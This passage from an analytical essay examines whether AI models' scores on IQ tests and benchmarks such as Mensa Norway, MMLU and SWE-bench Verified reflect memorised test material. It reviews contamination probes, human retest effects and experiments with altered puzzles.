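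An undated article by Diakov reports that an AI had reached Mensa level on an offline test for the first time, ahead of 98% of people. Diakov gives neither the model's name nor its score. The 98th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 131, so the article may refer to these results or to slightly earlier ones. Diakov adds that the best model two years earlier scored 92. Without a date, that score could be o1's or that of a model o1 overtook.

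The rise on the offline test is better evidence of progress than the rise on the public one, where a perfect paper scores only about 150. Jaš's straight-line projection of 170 on the public test for September 2026 was therefore impossible to reach, while the offline projection of 140 for June was only slightly too high. The ceiling also limits the gap between a model's scores on the two tests. The two leading models of December 2025 each had a gap of 14 points, compared with o3's 20, but a model that scores 136 offline cannot have a gap of more than about 14, however many public answers it has memorized. A shrinking gap among the best models is therefore not evidence that contamination has declined.

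The offline test may also be nearing a limit. Several versions of GPT-5.6 have exactly the same score, although they differ in size and in how they receive the puzzles. They may all fail the same few puzzles and solve the rest, or the conversion to IQ may be too coarse to separate them.

### What secrecy cannot rule out

Questions kept offline can still be familiar to a model. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI's researchers acknowledge that a model may have been exposed to similar material indirectly or learned the format.

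Willison (2024) quotes an announcement by François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, that o3 had solved 75.7% of an unpublished set of ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that GPT models had never shown before, but also that OpenAI had trained the version tested on the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, and o3 still had to work out the rules of the hidden ones itself. However, its score combines whatever general skill it had with practice on the format.

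Unpublished questions also become less secret with use. To test a commercial model, TrackingAI has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and it sends them again for each new model and each repeated run. If it tested GPT-5.6 with the same questions it used in September 2024, developers had been receiving them for almost two years. A developer that trained on its records of users' requests and the model's responses could include the questions unintentionally. Those records would have no answer key, but many of the model's own answers would be correct.

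Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem with GSM1k. They believed that companies do not usually train on questions received this way, but they still held back a small number of finished problems that no model had seen. If a later model did better on the problems already sent out than on the reserved ones, a leak would be the likely reason. They also promised to publish the whole test by June 2025, so GSM1k was a fresh test only for a limited time.

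Annual exams provide new questions without any need for secrecy, but the questions stop being new even sooner. GPT-5.2 solved every problem on the 2025 AIME papers, according to Parsers VC. American students took that exam in February 2025, and the model's knowledge cutoff is August 2025, so the problems and their published solutions could have been in its training data. Its perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same score from a model whose training data ended in January 2025.

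## Whether models have memorised the tests

A gap between public and offline scores is only indirect evidence of contamination. Researchers can test for memorisation more directly by searching the text a model may have trained on, or by checking whether the model can reproduce the questions. Outsiders cannot search o1's training data, but they can check what is available online about the Mensa Norway puzzles.

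### What o1 could have read

Mensa Norway's test page explains the solution to an easy example in words, but its 35 scored puzzles are pictures labelled only with text such as "Exercise 12". The page sends visitors' answers to a separate scoring service, so its text probably doesn't include the correct answers. A developer who collected only that text would get the solved example but no description of the scored puzzles.

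But other people have written about the puzzles. One well-liked post on the question-and-answer site Puzzling Stack Exchange answers a "Mensa Norway Question" about squares and dots on a vertical line. Another contributor tested an answer to a Mensa puzzle by retaking the online test with different choices and seeing how the score changed. Written solutions to all 35 Norwegian puzzles are also online, each giving the letter of the answer and a short explanation of the rule. One rule, used in several of the later puzzles, is that the third picture in a row keeps only the lines that appear in just one of the first two. It is unclear whether these solutions were online before OpenAI collected o1's training data.

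Memorised explanations of the puzzles would have helped o1 more than memorised answer letters. Lott described the puzzles in his own words, so o1 would first have had to recognise which puzzle he was describing. If it had memorised the rule, it would then only have needed to apply it.

An answer key for one version of a test may also be useless on another. In *Visual IQ test challenges*, a video-game forum thread probably from 2015, one user found the answers to Mensa Finland's 35-puzzle test in the page's source code and posted them all. Norwegian text left in the code suggests that Mensa Finland had adapted a Norwegian test. But the Finnish answer letters match the Norwegian ones on only three of the 35 puzzles, fewer than the six or so expected from guessing. A model that had memorised the Finnish key would therefore have gained nothing on Lott's test. Another user listed the ideas behind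 most of the puzzles, including rotation, reflection and addition. A model that learned that list would gain familiarity with the test.

A few remembered puzzles could have raised o1's score considerably. A blind guess is right one time in six on average, so remembering the answer to a puzzle that o1 could not solve would add five-sixths of a right answer, or 2.5 IQ points at three points per right answer. Eight such puzzles would account for the 20-point gap between the public score of 120 and an offline score of about 100. People who ask for help online also tend to ask about the hard puzzles, where memory would help most.

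The *OpenAI o1 System Card* describes the training data only in general terms. OpenAI (2024) trained o1-preview and o1-mini on public data, including web pages and open-source datasets, on non-public data from partners, such as paywalled content and specialised archives, and on datasets it developed itself. It calls reasoning data a key component of the public data. Forum threads and puzzle solutions would fit this description, but so would many other kinds of text. The filters OpenAI describes reduce personal information and keep out harmful content, so they would not catch an IQ test. OpenAI may well have searched the data for the benchmarks on which it reports results, as it did for GPT-4, but it had little reason to look for a free Mensa test.

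### How the probes work

If a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for the test questions. They usually split a question into overlapping runs of words and count how many occur in the data. A 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight words. If ten of them turn up in one document, that document almost certainly contains the question or a lightly edited copy. If the training data is secret, as it is for o1, researchers can search the web instead, but a match shows only that the developer could have collected the question. This method also works poorly for matrix puzzles, because two descriptions of the same picture may share hardly any eight-word runs.

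Another approach is to ask the model to recite test questions. A researcher can give a test's name and a question number and ask for the text, or hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. It helps to hide a wrong answer, because a model can work out the right one from the subject matter but is much less likely to produce the exact wording of a wrong one unless it has seen the question.

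Statistical tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token of a passage. A simple measure of familiarity is the average of their logarithms:

familiarity = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the average would be −0.22, and at 0.2 it would be −1.61. A value closer to zero means that the model assigned the text a higher probability per token. Zhang and colleagues used probabilities this way to check whether models had memorised GSM8k. But models also assign high probabilities to plain, formulaic text they have never seen, so researchers need similar new text for comparison.

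Some statistical tests for memorisation need only the model's output. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) explain in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* that a model that has memorised an item tends to produce a "peaked" distribution, with very high probability on one continuation. This is of little use when the item is a matrix puzzle with a lettered answer, because a model will pick the same letter every time whether it reliably solves the puzzle or remembers the answer.

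### Questionnaires that models recognise

Many psychological questionnaires are public and widely used, which makes them a good place to look for memorised items. Han, Song and colleagues (*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, 2025) gave 21 models tasks based on four of them, covering personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits. Unlike in IQ tests, people rate statements about themselves, and no rating is right or wrong.

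The researchers measured item memorisation by asking a model to fill in a missing key word and to write out a statement given only the questionnaire's name and the statement's number. They measured evaluation memorisation by asking it to match statements to traits and work out how many points each response earned. They measured target score matching by naming a score and asking the model to choose responses that would produce it.

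| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out a statement (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general definition of the trait |
| Fill in the key word | 39% | 79% | No reliable baseline |
| Match statements to traits (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 by chance with five traits |
| Give the points for each response (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 by chance on a five-point scale |
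| Reach a chosen score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 by chance on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires are strongly contaminated, but their results support this more for some models than for others. GPT-5 has clearly memorised many of the statements, and the two Claude models restored about 65% of the key words. But the average model's attempt to write out a statement was no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait would be. GPT-4o did somewhat better, at 0.40. It is the only one of the 21 models whose public and offline IQ-test scores CryptoSlate also reported.

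The high scores on the other tasks are weaker evidence of memorisation. Someone who has never seen the questionnaire can tell that a statement about being reserved concerns extraversion, and which response makes a person look more outgoing. A model that understands English can therefore match statements to traits and aim for a chosen score without having memorised anything. This skill is a serious problem for personality tests, because a model can produce whatever profile the prompt seems to call for. It does not help on an IQ test, because knowing how the test is scored does not reveal the right answers.

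### An audit of MMLU

Reddy M and Karmakar examined MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, that developers have often used to compare their models with human experts. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on nine questions from each subject, 513 in all.

They first searched the web for each question and read the short extracts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the extracts contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall, ranging from 10.3% in the humanities to 18.1% in science and mathematics. Figures for single subjects are much less reliable. The 67% reported for philosophy, for example, is six questions out of nine.

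Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised accuracy by between 3 and 5.4 percentage points, depending on the field. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, multiplying a model accuracy figure by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4. For science and mathematics, that gives 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054. They in effect assume that 40% of models' right answers on flagged questions come from exposure. If the true share were 10%, the gain in science and mathematics would be 1.3 points. A direct measurement would compare accuracy on flagged questions with accuracy on clean questions of equal difficulty.

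The researchers then tested whether the models could restore hidden text. In one task, they hid a wrong answer, told the model which answer was right, and counted a reply as a match if it shared at least half the words of the hidden option. In the other, they blanked out the longest word in the question. On average, the six models succeeded at one task or the other on 72.5% of questions. That is far above the rate of contamination the web search found, but much of it could be good guessing. If "organelle" is missing from a biology question that begins "Which organelle produces…", a well-read person has a fair chance of restoring it. Wrong answers can be predictable too, especially when the options are numbers in a series. On the strictest measure, which required restoring a wrong option exactly, the average was 14.2%.

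DeepSeek-R1 never restored a hidden word or option exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as memory of the questions' content but not their wording. A fault in how the researchers' program read R1's replies could produce the same pattern, because a reasoning model's long reply can share many words with a hidden option without matching it. Such a fault would also explain why R1 answered only 29% of a separate set of 100 MMLU questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Anyone who applied these probes to o1 would need to rule that out.

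Those 100 questions came from a check on whether rewording lowers accuracy. GPT-4o rewrote each question to refer to key people or things indirectly, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points according to one table and 11.5 according to another. GPT-4o was the only model that did not do worse, perhaps because the rewordings were its own.

### From recall to a higher score

A model can fail to recite a question that was in its training data. It may remember how to solve the question but not the wording, or it may need a different prompt. It may have seen only a paraphrase, which was enough to raise the score in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Developers also train models not to recite training data. When OpenAI asked o1-preview and o1-mini to do so, the models refused in nearly every case. If o1 had refused to recite a Mensa puzzle, that would have been very weak evidence that it had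 never seen one.

A model that can recite a test question may not have scored any higher because of it. The training text may have included the question without the answer, or the model may be able to solve the problem anyway. To show that memory raised a score, researchers have to show that the model does better on the questions it can recite, or add test questions to a model's training data and measure the effect.

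OpenAI found such a link in a test that it had helped create. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model receives a bug report and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model does not see. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 with the help of software engineers, and AI developers then widely reported their models' scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

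For each task, GPT-5 questioned three models from different developers for up to 15 turns, changing its approach based on what worked. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply contained, and a second check made sure GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers when given little more than a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

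GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for, but GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that the software's developers had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were generally more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

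The same audit found faults that lowered scores. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole set. Often the tests rejected fixes that worked. A model without inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. When scores are this close to the limit, remembering a few details can decide which model ranks first.

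OpenAI's admission is strong evidence because it concerns the company's own models and a test it had promoted, although a developer loses less by giving up a test on which progress has slowed than by giving up a new one. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The company's probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix, but OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken.

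SWE-bench was much easier for models to memorise than the Mensa test. Its software projects are widely used and discussed, and their code contains the solutions in the form that the models have to produce. Written solutions to the Mensa puzzles are probably much rarer, and o1 would have had to connect them with Lott's descriptions of the puzzles. o1 is therefore unlikely to have memorised the whole test, but it could have memorised the rules of some of the harder puzzles.

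## What practice does for people and prior exposure does for models

Knowing some of the rules in advance also helps people. Schools and employers often test the same applicants twice, and many applicants prepare, so psychologists have measured the benefit and can roughly estimate it in IQ points. For models, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the training data, and the effects can be much larger.

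### What a second attempt is worth

A retest effect is the gain people make when they take the same test, or a similar one, again. Researchers usually report it in standard deviations, each worth 15 IQ points.

Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points, when people retook a test. A gain of this size moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 60th and would take little more than one extra right answer on the public test. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 122 studies, and Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) describe the effects as similar in size.

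The gain depends on how people prepare and how closely the second test resembles the first. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) gives ranges from several reviews. The table's last two columns convert these ranges to IQ points and correct answers on the public test, at three IQ points per correct answer.

| Preparation | Gain in standard deviations | IQ points | Right answers |
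|---|---|---|---|
| Having taken a different version of the test | 0.22–0.23 | 3.3–3.5 | about 1 |
| Having taken the identical test | 0.37–0.42 | 5.6–6.3 | about 2 |
| Practising sample questions | 0.22–0.40 | 3.3–6.0 | 1 to 2 |
| Coaching, with instruction and feedback | 0.33–0.64 | 5.0–9.6 | 2 to 3 |

People who retake the same test therefore gain only two or three IQ points more than people who have taken a similar one. This is far less than the gap of about 20 points between o1's public score and its probable offline score. But people who retake a test have usually not seen the answers, whereas a model may have trained on written solutions. A closer human parallel is the applicant who memorises questions and passes them on. Sommer and Arendasy report that when publishers reuse such questions, the questions become easier and separate strong from weak candidates less well. Scores may also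 become more closely related to long-term memory.

People who retake a test often gain almost as much when the new questions differ from the old ones only in surface features as when the questions are identical. For example, someone who has solved a puzzle with triangles keeps most of the benefit when the publisher replaces them with stars.

*Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) found much larger gains among 203 people tested three times on reasoning, speed, memory and creativity. Overall scores rose by about 10.45 IQ points from each session to the next, or about 21 points by the third. Memory improved most and creativity least.

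Averaging subtests may explain part of the difference from the earlier reviews. Suppose four subtests each show a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and correlate at 0.4. Their average varies less between people than any single subtest, with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the same gain is 0.4/0.74 = 0.54 standard deviations on the combined scale. This would not explain the whole difference, and the smaller figures are probably a better guide to a test with only one type of question.

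In *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability*, Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019) gave people a matrix puzzle test seven times. Scores rose most at the second session, then by smaller amounts up to the fourth, and then levelled off. Anxiety lowered scores in the first two sessions, but much less in the second, so some of the gain between them came from people being calmer. That part of the gain has no obvious equivalent in a language model.

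### What people learn from practice

Jendryczko and colleagues describe three ways practice could raise scores. It might improve the ability the test measures, teach tricks that work only on that test, or remove obstacles such as anxiety and misunderstood instructions. They consider the evidence mixed on how much each contributes.

Sommer and Arendasy favour the explanation that people learn better strategies with practice. In their view, when people find questions fairly easy, they have enough attention left to learn which approach works on which kind of question, and they gradually choose better approaches even with little or no feedback. In an eye-tracking study they cite, people used more effective strategies after a tutorial on solving the test questions.

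This explanation predicts that more able people gain more from practice, since they find more of the questions easy. Earlier studies found such a difference, but Pallentin and colleagues found that overall scores in their sample rose at about the same rate whatever people's initial level.

Matrix puzzles also have conventions that an experienced person can exploit. *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*, by Weber, Jelen and colleagues, points out that a traditional puzzle uses each rule only once, so someone who has found an addition rule and a rotation rule can exclude both when looking for the third. The researchers compared a traditional test with one in which rules could repeat. Among 258 people, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.87, so the convention has little effect on how people rank. It could still raise everyone's score by a similar amount, which a correlation would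 not reveal.

Practice seems to raise IQ scores without raising the general factor, g. Subtests in an IQ battery differ in their g loading, which is how closely scores on them follow g. Armstrong and Woodley (2014), citing work by Arthur Jensen and by Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues, report that retest gains are clearly larger on the subtests with the lowest loadings. If practice improved general ability, the gains should be largest on the subtests with the highest loadings. Sommer and Arendasy conclude from other evidence that gains from retesting and coaching do not extend beyond the narrow skill that people practised.

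Even so, practice doesn't necessarily make a test invalid. In the studies that Sommer and Arendasy review, test scores related to broader abilities in the same way however much people had prepared, so the test can still distinguish an able person from a less able one when both have practised. But comparing a practised person with an unpractised one can mislead, because a coached candidate can score nine points higher than an equally able uncoached one. Comparing o1 with Mensa Norway's norm group carries the same risk, and o1 may have had far more practice than any coached candidate.

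### Networks trained on a million matrix puzzles

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, examined what very heavy practice on matrix puzzles does to a neural network. They noted that too much preparation can invalidate an IQ test even for people, and expected the problem to be worse for networks because they memorise so well. They generated the puzzles with a program, which let them control exactly which rules a network had practised.

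Each rule in these puzzles combines a relation, an object and an attribute. One rule might make the colour of the shapes darken steadily along a row. Another might apply "exclusive or" (XOR) to the positions of shapes, keeping only those filled in exactly one of two pictures. The program allowed 29 of these combinations and put between one and four in each puzzle. The training set had 1.2 million puzzles, each with eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

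Standard image-recognition networks did badly. The researchers' own design, which compares the cells of the grid in pairs and scores each possible answer, solved 62.6% of new puzzles built from the rules it had practised. They then retrained it without certain kinds of puzzle and tested it on those.

| What was new in the test puzzles | Accuracy on practised kinds | Accuracy on the new kind |
|---|---|---|
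| Only the individual puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Shades and sizes in between the practised ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Familiar rules in new pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Familiar relations, objects and attributes in new combinations | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Shades and sizes beyond the practised range | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The new puzzles may also differ in difficulty, so the drop within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. The network had partial success when familiar rules appeared in new pairs. It did no better than guessing on rules about the colour of shapes, although it had been trained on rules about the colour of lines. Barrett and colleagues expect that people would manage this step easily, so that anyone who had grasped XOR for line colours could also use it for shape colours.

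In another version, the network also had to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle. Accuracy on practised kinds rose to 76.9%, and accuracy on familiar rules in new pairs rose from 41.9% to 56.3%. Accuracy on the colour of shapes stayed at 13.0%. Having to state the rules helped the network recombine what it had practised but did not help it go beyond that. This fits ARC Prize's suggestion that written steps let o1 combine memorised routines in new ways, though the two systems are too different for this to be direct evidence.

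The failures on new colours and sizes probably do not carry over to o1. The 2018 network was trained only on grids and had to learn from pixels what a shape or a colour was. o1 was trained on a vast amount of text, and Lott's descriptions gave the shapes and colours in words, so replacing triangles with stars should affect its performance much less.

The high score in the first row, 62.6%, is more relevant because it depended on familiar rules even though none of the test puzzles had appeared in training. A model could likewise do well on an offline test whose puzzles use the usual rules of matrix tests, and still fail on a puzzle with an unusual rule.

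Barrett and colleagues also trained a network that saw only the eight answer options and never the grid. It scored 22.4%, nearly twice the rate of guessing, because the options themselves contained clues. For example, when test writers make wrong options by altering the right one, the option that shares the most features with the others is often correct. A model or an experienced person could pick up some points on Mensa Norway's test this way. Giving a model that test's six options without the grid would show how many.

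### Training on reworded questions

Barrett and colleagues changed which rules a network practised, while Yang and colleagues changed how closely the training questions resembled the test. Yang's experiments with Llama 2 in 2023 covered school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. To make the training material, the team had a strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrite each test question until a check for overlapping text no longer flagged it. The finished set therefore passed the kind of filter that developers were using.

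Llama 2 13B's accuracy on MMLU, a 57-subject test of general knowledge, rose from 54.8% to 85.9% after it was trained on reworded versions of the questions 16 times. When the questions and options were translated into Chinese instead, it scored 80.9% on the English original. The model had evidently learned something that did not depend on the wording or even the language.

In the programming results, the benefit shrinks as the copies become less similar. The model was CodeLlama 13B, a version of Llama for writing code, and the test consisted of short Python programs.

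| Training material | Accuracy on the original test |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Solutions translated into C, another language | 48.2% |
| Solutions translated into five other languages | 67.1% |
| Reworded versions in Python | 81.1% |
| The test itself | 100% |

The model gained 64 percentage points from the test itself, 45 from a version reworded in the same language, and only 12 from a translation into C. Several translations together helped much more than one. GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored 67.0% at the time.

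The pattern resembles the one in people, for whom near copies help almost as much as identical questions, but the size of the effect differs. People who have taken the identical test before score about 6 IQ points higher, while a small model went from solving a third of the programming problems to four-fifths. But the model had trained repeatedly on rewordings of the test with their solutions, which is more like studying an answer key than taking an exam twice.

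Yang and colleagues had good reason to make the exposure as strong as possible, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to the effect of accidental exposure. They also found rewordings of 12.8% of the test's problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote for training other models. A developer who asks one model to write exercises for another can therefore introduce near copies of test problems by accident.

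The experiment also doesn't show whether the models recalled answers or got better at the type of question in the tests, because the rewordings covered the tests as a whole. Spiesberger and colleagues found equal gains on copied and uncopied questions, which suggests that skill with the type of question can account for most of the improvement. Training on descriptions of some matrix puzzles could therefore have raised o1's score on others, including Lott's unpublished ones.

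Developers have since begun to look for near copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including AIME problems and school arithmetic. The check looks for identical passages, near duplicates, and tasks that mean the same thing. This is much better than the 50-character rule OpenAI used for GPT-4, but it only covers tests that the developer has thought to include, and the paper's 12 groups of benchmarks contain no IQ test.

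### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare test familiarity, a weaker form of exposure, to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban this training, and athletes generally adopted it. The researchers likewise propose giving every language model the same practice before comparing them.

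Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k. Researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before comparing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics exercises before comparing them on GSM8k. This reduced the newer models' lead to half a point on each test.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. Using only the older models, they gave practice to one group and not the other. The practised group scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8k, similar to the newer models' original lead. On a 35-question test, those leads would be worth about three and eight right answers, or 9 and 23 IQ points, while coaching raises a person's score by at most about 10 IQ points.

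These figures don't apply directly to o1. Older models often had almost no practice of this kind, and some started at the level of pure guessing, whereas o1's predecessors had already been trained extensively on questions and answers. But the comparison shows that familiarity alone can produce gaps as large as the one between o1's public score and the human average.

Another experiment isolated the effect of the answer format. ARC Challenge (unrelated to ARC Prize) is a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. In their usual form, the model sees no lettered options, and the answer to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. On these versions, newer models had almost no lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the same answers under the letters A to D and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4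 on HellaSwag. Memorised questions can hardly explain the change, since the questions were the same, but the newer models were better at picking a letter. Smaller models in particular are often biased towards "A".

Lott's test labels its answer options with six letters, so a model that handles lettered options badly will lose points however well it reasons. This probably matters more for weak or old models than for o1. People in the norm group learned to use lettered options at school, so a model without that skill starts at a disadvantage, and practice makes the comparison fairer in this respect.

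The method could in principle show how much of o1's lead over its rivals came from familiarity. A researcher would train o1 and the others on the same large collection of matrix puzzles, then test them on new ones. Any lead that remained would reflect something this practice could not supply, and the rest would have come from familiarity. Outsiders cannot do this with o1 because OpenAI has not released its parameters.

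The proposal resembles what test publishers already do for people. According to Sommer and Arendasy, universities and companies increasingly offer free practice material so that candidates whose parents can pay for coaching have no advantage. They add that publishers then need harder questions, because practice raises everyone's scores.

### How exposure fades

A model may also lose what it has memorised. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven common tests into the training data at random points. Some questions appeared 4 times, some 12 and some as many as 144, while another 10,000 were left out. The difference in accuracy between the inserted questions and those left out measures the effect of exposure.

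The effect depends on how much other data the model trains on. A widely used rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. With that amount, exposure had a strong effect, and the larger model gained more from a few exposures than the smaller one did.

| Model size | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
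| 124 million parameters | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Most current models train on much more text than this. When the smaller model trained on 15 times the recommended amount, 12 exposures no longer made a measurable difference. In another run, the researchers inserted the questions early and then continued with new text. After a further five times the recommended amount, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on those it had never seen. The new text was essential, because some of the advantage remained when the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens.

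The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, inserting questions from four tests partway through its training. Accuracy on those tests rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step of training. The share of an earlier adjustment that remains after T further steps is:

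w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

λ is the strength of the decay and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1 (invented but realistic values), each step keeps 99.997% of what was there, so about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models lost their advantage faster than this formula predicts, because new adjustments also overwrite old ones. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data.

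Contamination can still inflate large models' scores. Meta estimated that overlap with the training data may have raised Llama 3's HellaSwag score by as much as 14 points, a finding Bordt and colleagues cite. One possible reason is that copies of popular tests appear throughout the training data. In the experiments, questions spread evenly across training had a larger effect than questions concentrated near the beginning or end.

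Unlike HellaSwag, the Mensa Norway puzzles probably have written solutions on only a few web pages, so o1's training data might have included them a handful of times at most. If o1 saw them early in training, later text could have erased most of the effect. But larger models memorise more from the same number of exposures. With the same training text, four exposures raised accuracy by 5 points in the model with 124 million parameters and by 20 in the one with 1.6 billion. o1 is probably much larger than either, and OpenAI has not published its size or the amount of text it trained on.

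Bordt and colleagues also tested only exact copies, removing near duplicates so that one question could not help with another. Their results therefore apply to a memorised Mensa solution, but not to general skill with matrix puzzles. Training on many similar exercises reinforces that skill, even if the model forgets each individual exercise. The newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study still had the benefit of such practice at the end of training.

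### Exposure during reinforcement learning

o1 differs from the models in most of these experiments in how its training ended. Barrett, Yang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Bordt, with their respective colleagues, all trained models to reproduce given answers or text. OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which o1 learned from its own attempts. The results on forgetting apply mainly to the earlier phase, when the model was reading large amounts of new text.

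Reinforcement learning came after pretraining, so the effect of any material o1 was trained on in that phase had less time to fade. If OpenAI repeated the same problems, their effect would also have faded more slowly, judging by the run in which Bordt and colleagues repeated their data. Logic or pattern puzzles used in this phase could therefore have influenced o1's score more than the same puzzles on a web page in its pretraining data. OpenAI has not said whether it used such puzzles.

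Reinforcement learning would probably also help in a different way from training on written solutions. A written solution shows the model a particular answer, while reinforcement learning rewards steps that reach the answer, and the same steps may work on other problems. This is closer to how people improve by keeping strategies that worked. Such gains remain narrow in people, but o1's training also improved its results in mathematics and programming, so the human pattern may not apply to it.

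The design Barrett and colleagues used in 2018 would suit this problem well. A researcher could use reinforcement learning to train an open reasoning model on verbalised matrix puzzles with some rules left out, then test it on the omitted rules. If the model improved only on the practised rules, a high score on a Mensa test would mainly reflect familiarity. If it also improved on the omitted ones, part of the gain would be a more general skill at finding rules.

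## What happens when the puzzles are changed

Outsiders cannot retrain o1, but they can change the questions they give it. An altered item is a test question changed so that a remembered answer or routine no longer works, while the reasoning needed to solve it stays the same. A model that solves the original but fails the altered version was probably relying on a remembered answer or a habit that usually works on such questions. Altered items can therefore expose test familiarity as well as contamination.

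### One puzzle in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies to study how people draw analogies. The solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way:

a b c d → a b c e

i j k l → ?

The last letter moves on by one place in the alphabet, so most people answer i j k m. To alter the puzzle, a tester can ask the solver to use an invented alphabet:

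q m c x h t b r k z f w a n j p v d s g y e l o i u

h t b r → h t b k

s g y e → ?

In this alphabet, h, t, b, r and k are consecutive letters. The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The letter after e is l, so s g y e becomes s g y l. A solver that reverted to the normal alphabet would answer s g y f.

An altered puzzle may be harder than the original, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the solver was relying on memory. Finding a letter in an unfamiliar list, for example, takes more effort than recalling which letter follows l. Researchers can allow for this by giving both versions to people and subtracting any drop in their scores, as with the offline test. They can also make a change that cannot affect the difficulty, such as putting a new number into a problem whose solution works for any number. The comparison with people is usually more convincing,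 though people and models may find different things hard. Neither method helps if scores are close to zero or 100%, because they have little room to differ.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Researchers have argued about these puzzles since Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave them to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of letter-string problem and did well on several other kinds of analogy. Webb and his colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy, without any training on these tasks.

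Damian Hodel and Jevin West disputed this in *Response* (2023). They shuffled the alphabet and used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did significantly worse on the altered problems, while people still did well. Hodel and West used the human scores mainly to check that the altered problems were fair.

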